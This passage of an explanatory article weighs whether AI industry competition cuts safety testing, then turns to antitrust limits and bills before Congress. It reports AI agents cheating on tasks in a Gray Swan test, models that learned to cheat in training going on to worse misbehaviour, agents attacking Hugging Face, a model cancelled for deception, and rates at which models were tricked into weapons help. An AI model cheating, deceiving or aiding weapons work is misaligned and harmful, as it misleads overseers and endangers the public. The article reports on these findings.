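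Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and ran each variant five times. The table shows eight of the 20 models it tested:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
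| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models differ more from one another than Neon does from the best model in the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Google made both while facing the same competitors, so competition alone cannot explain the difference. Newer training methods probably explain part of it, and model size may too, since Flash models are Google's smaller ones.

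The small differences in the table could be due to chance. The test had at least 125 runs per model. If it had only 125, Neon cheated in about ten and Fable 5.2 in about five. The difference between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI's low cheating rates suggest that haste doesn't always make models worse. Its employees complained of tests lasting a few days, yet its models now cheat least. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September for deception. Those failures may have prompted the improvement. A test of ordinary office and programming tasks may also reveal little about what an agent would do when more is at stake, though Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that behaviour in the two settings is connected. Research by Anthropic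 supports this argument, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

Gray Swan also tried to trick models into helping with weapons. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Neon. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once about 25% of the time with Astra and 47% with Neon. Google's safeguards were weaker here than OpenAI's, but neither company's would stop a patient attacker for long without further measures, such as closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

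### Why the cause is hard to establish

Nobody knows what OpenAI and Google would have done without competition, so its effect on safety can't be known. OpenAI had little competition in early 2023 and spent six months on GPT-4, but that one case is a poor baseline because GPT-4 was a big jump in ability, OpenAI had less experience with testing, and part of the six months went into making the model more useful.

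Testing time per model can also fall while total testing rises. For example, a company might release one model a year and test it for 26 weeks, then later release 15 a year and test each for two weeks, or 30 weeks in all. If each model differs only slightly from the one before, the company may know its products better than before. If one of them has an unexpected new ability, two weeks may not be enough to notice it. The figures in the Financial Times are consistent with either possibility.

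Another difficulty is that people who think their employer is being reckless have more reason to call a journalist than people who think the testing was fine, and most of these sources cannot be named. Their accounts may still be accurate. OpenAI confirmed the main facts about GPT-4o, and Google's testers of Bard left a written record. But nobody knows how many launches went smoothly and produced no story.

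Companies facing the same competition have also behaved differently, so management and culture evidently matter too. Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI's testers had complained to the Financial Times that they often worked on earlier versions, and the company answered that these were basically identical to the final ones.

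The release of GPT-4o is the strongest evidence that competition reduced care, because the order of events is known. OpenAI set a launch date, probably with Google's conference in mind, then fitted the safety tests into the remaining days. The release of Bard is nearly as strong evidence, since Google lowered its standard within months of a competitor's launch. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody has produced a document or a witness to explain why the model card was late, and simple disorganisation would account for the delay.

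### Ways to ease the pressure

A company that tests for two weeks longer than its rivals may lose a third of its time in first place, but if they all test for two weeks longer, each model is released and overtaken two weeks later, and no company loses any of its lead. Companies that want to be more careful therefore have a reason to agree to test longer. In late September 2026, two days before Google announced Argon, President Trump gathered industry leaders to sign a joint safety agreement, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

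Competitors who agree to delay their products look like a cartel. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on price competition by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. AI companies defending a joint delay of their models would be making a very similar argument. Sharing test methods or warnings about a fault is much safer legally, since each company can still choose its own release dates.

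Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement. Still, the case shows why Amodei wanted protection, and why a government promise not to prosecute would not be enough, since private customers could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

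Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for companies to discuss safety, but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because the same companies would profit from agreeing on prices or keeping out newcomers, and an exemption would make such collusion harder to detect.

A law that applies to every company avoids the problem, because obeying it is not conspiracy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress, none of which had passed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

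| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties by acting in unintended ways, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

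Requiring approval before release would do the most to protect testing time, because no company could gain by skipping tests. Companies would still race to submit their models for approval, though, and an understaffed regulator would face the same pressure to work quickly that OpenAI's testers described.

Liability makes a company pay for damage that would otherwise fall on others. In the earlier example of a two-week delay that costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of damage on average, a company would wait if it had to pay for more than two-fifths of the damage. The weakness of liability is that some disasters would cost more than any company could pay.

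Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If each lead lasted the recent median time, first place would change hands about 11 times in that period. The best score on the Epoch index would rise by about 21 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The federal government has its own framework for evaluating frontier models, but the White House decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would cause a model to fail the evaluation.

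The usual objection to all of these proposals is that Chinese developers could catch up. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind, so a general delay of two weeks would reduce American companies' lead only slightly, while one of six months could eliminate it. American rules could still bind foreign companies that sell in the United States, but they could do little about a model that anyone can download.
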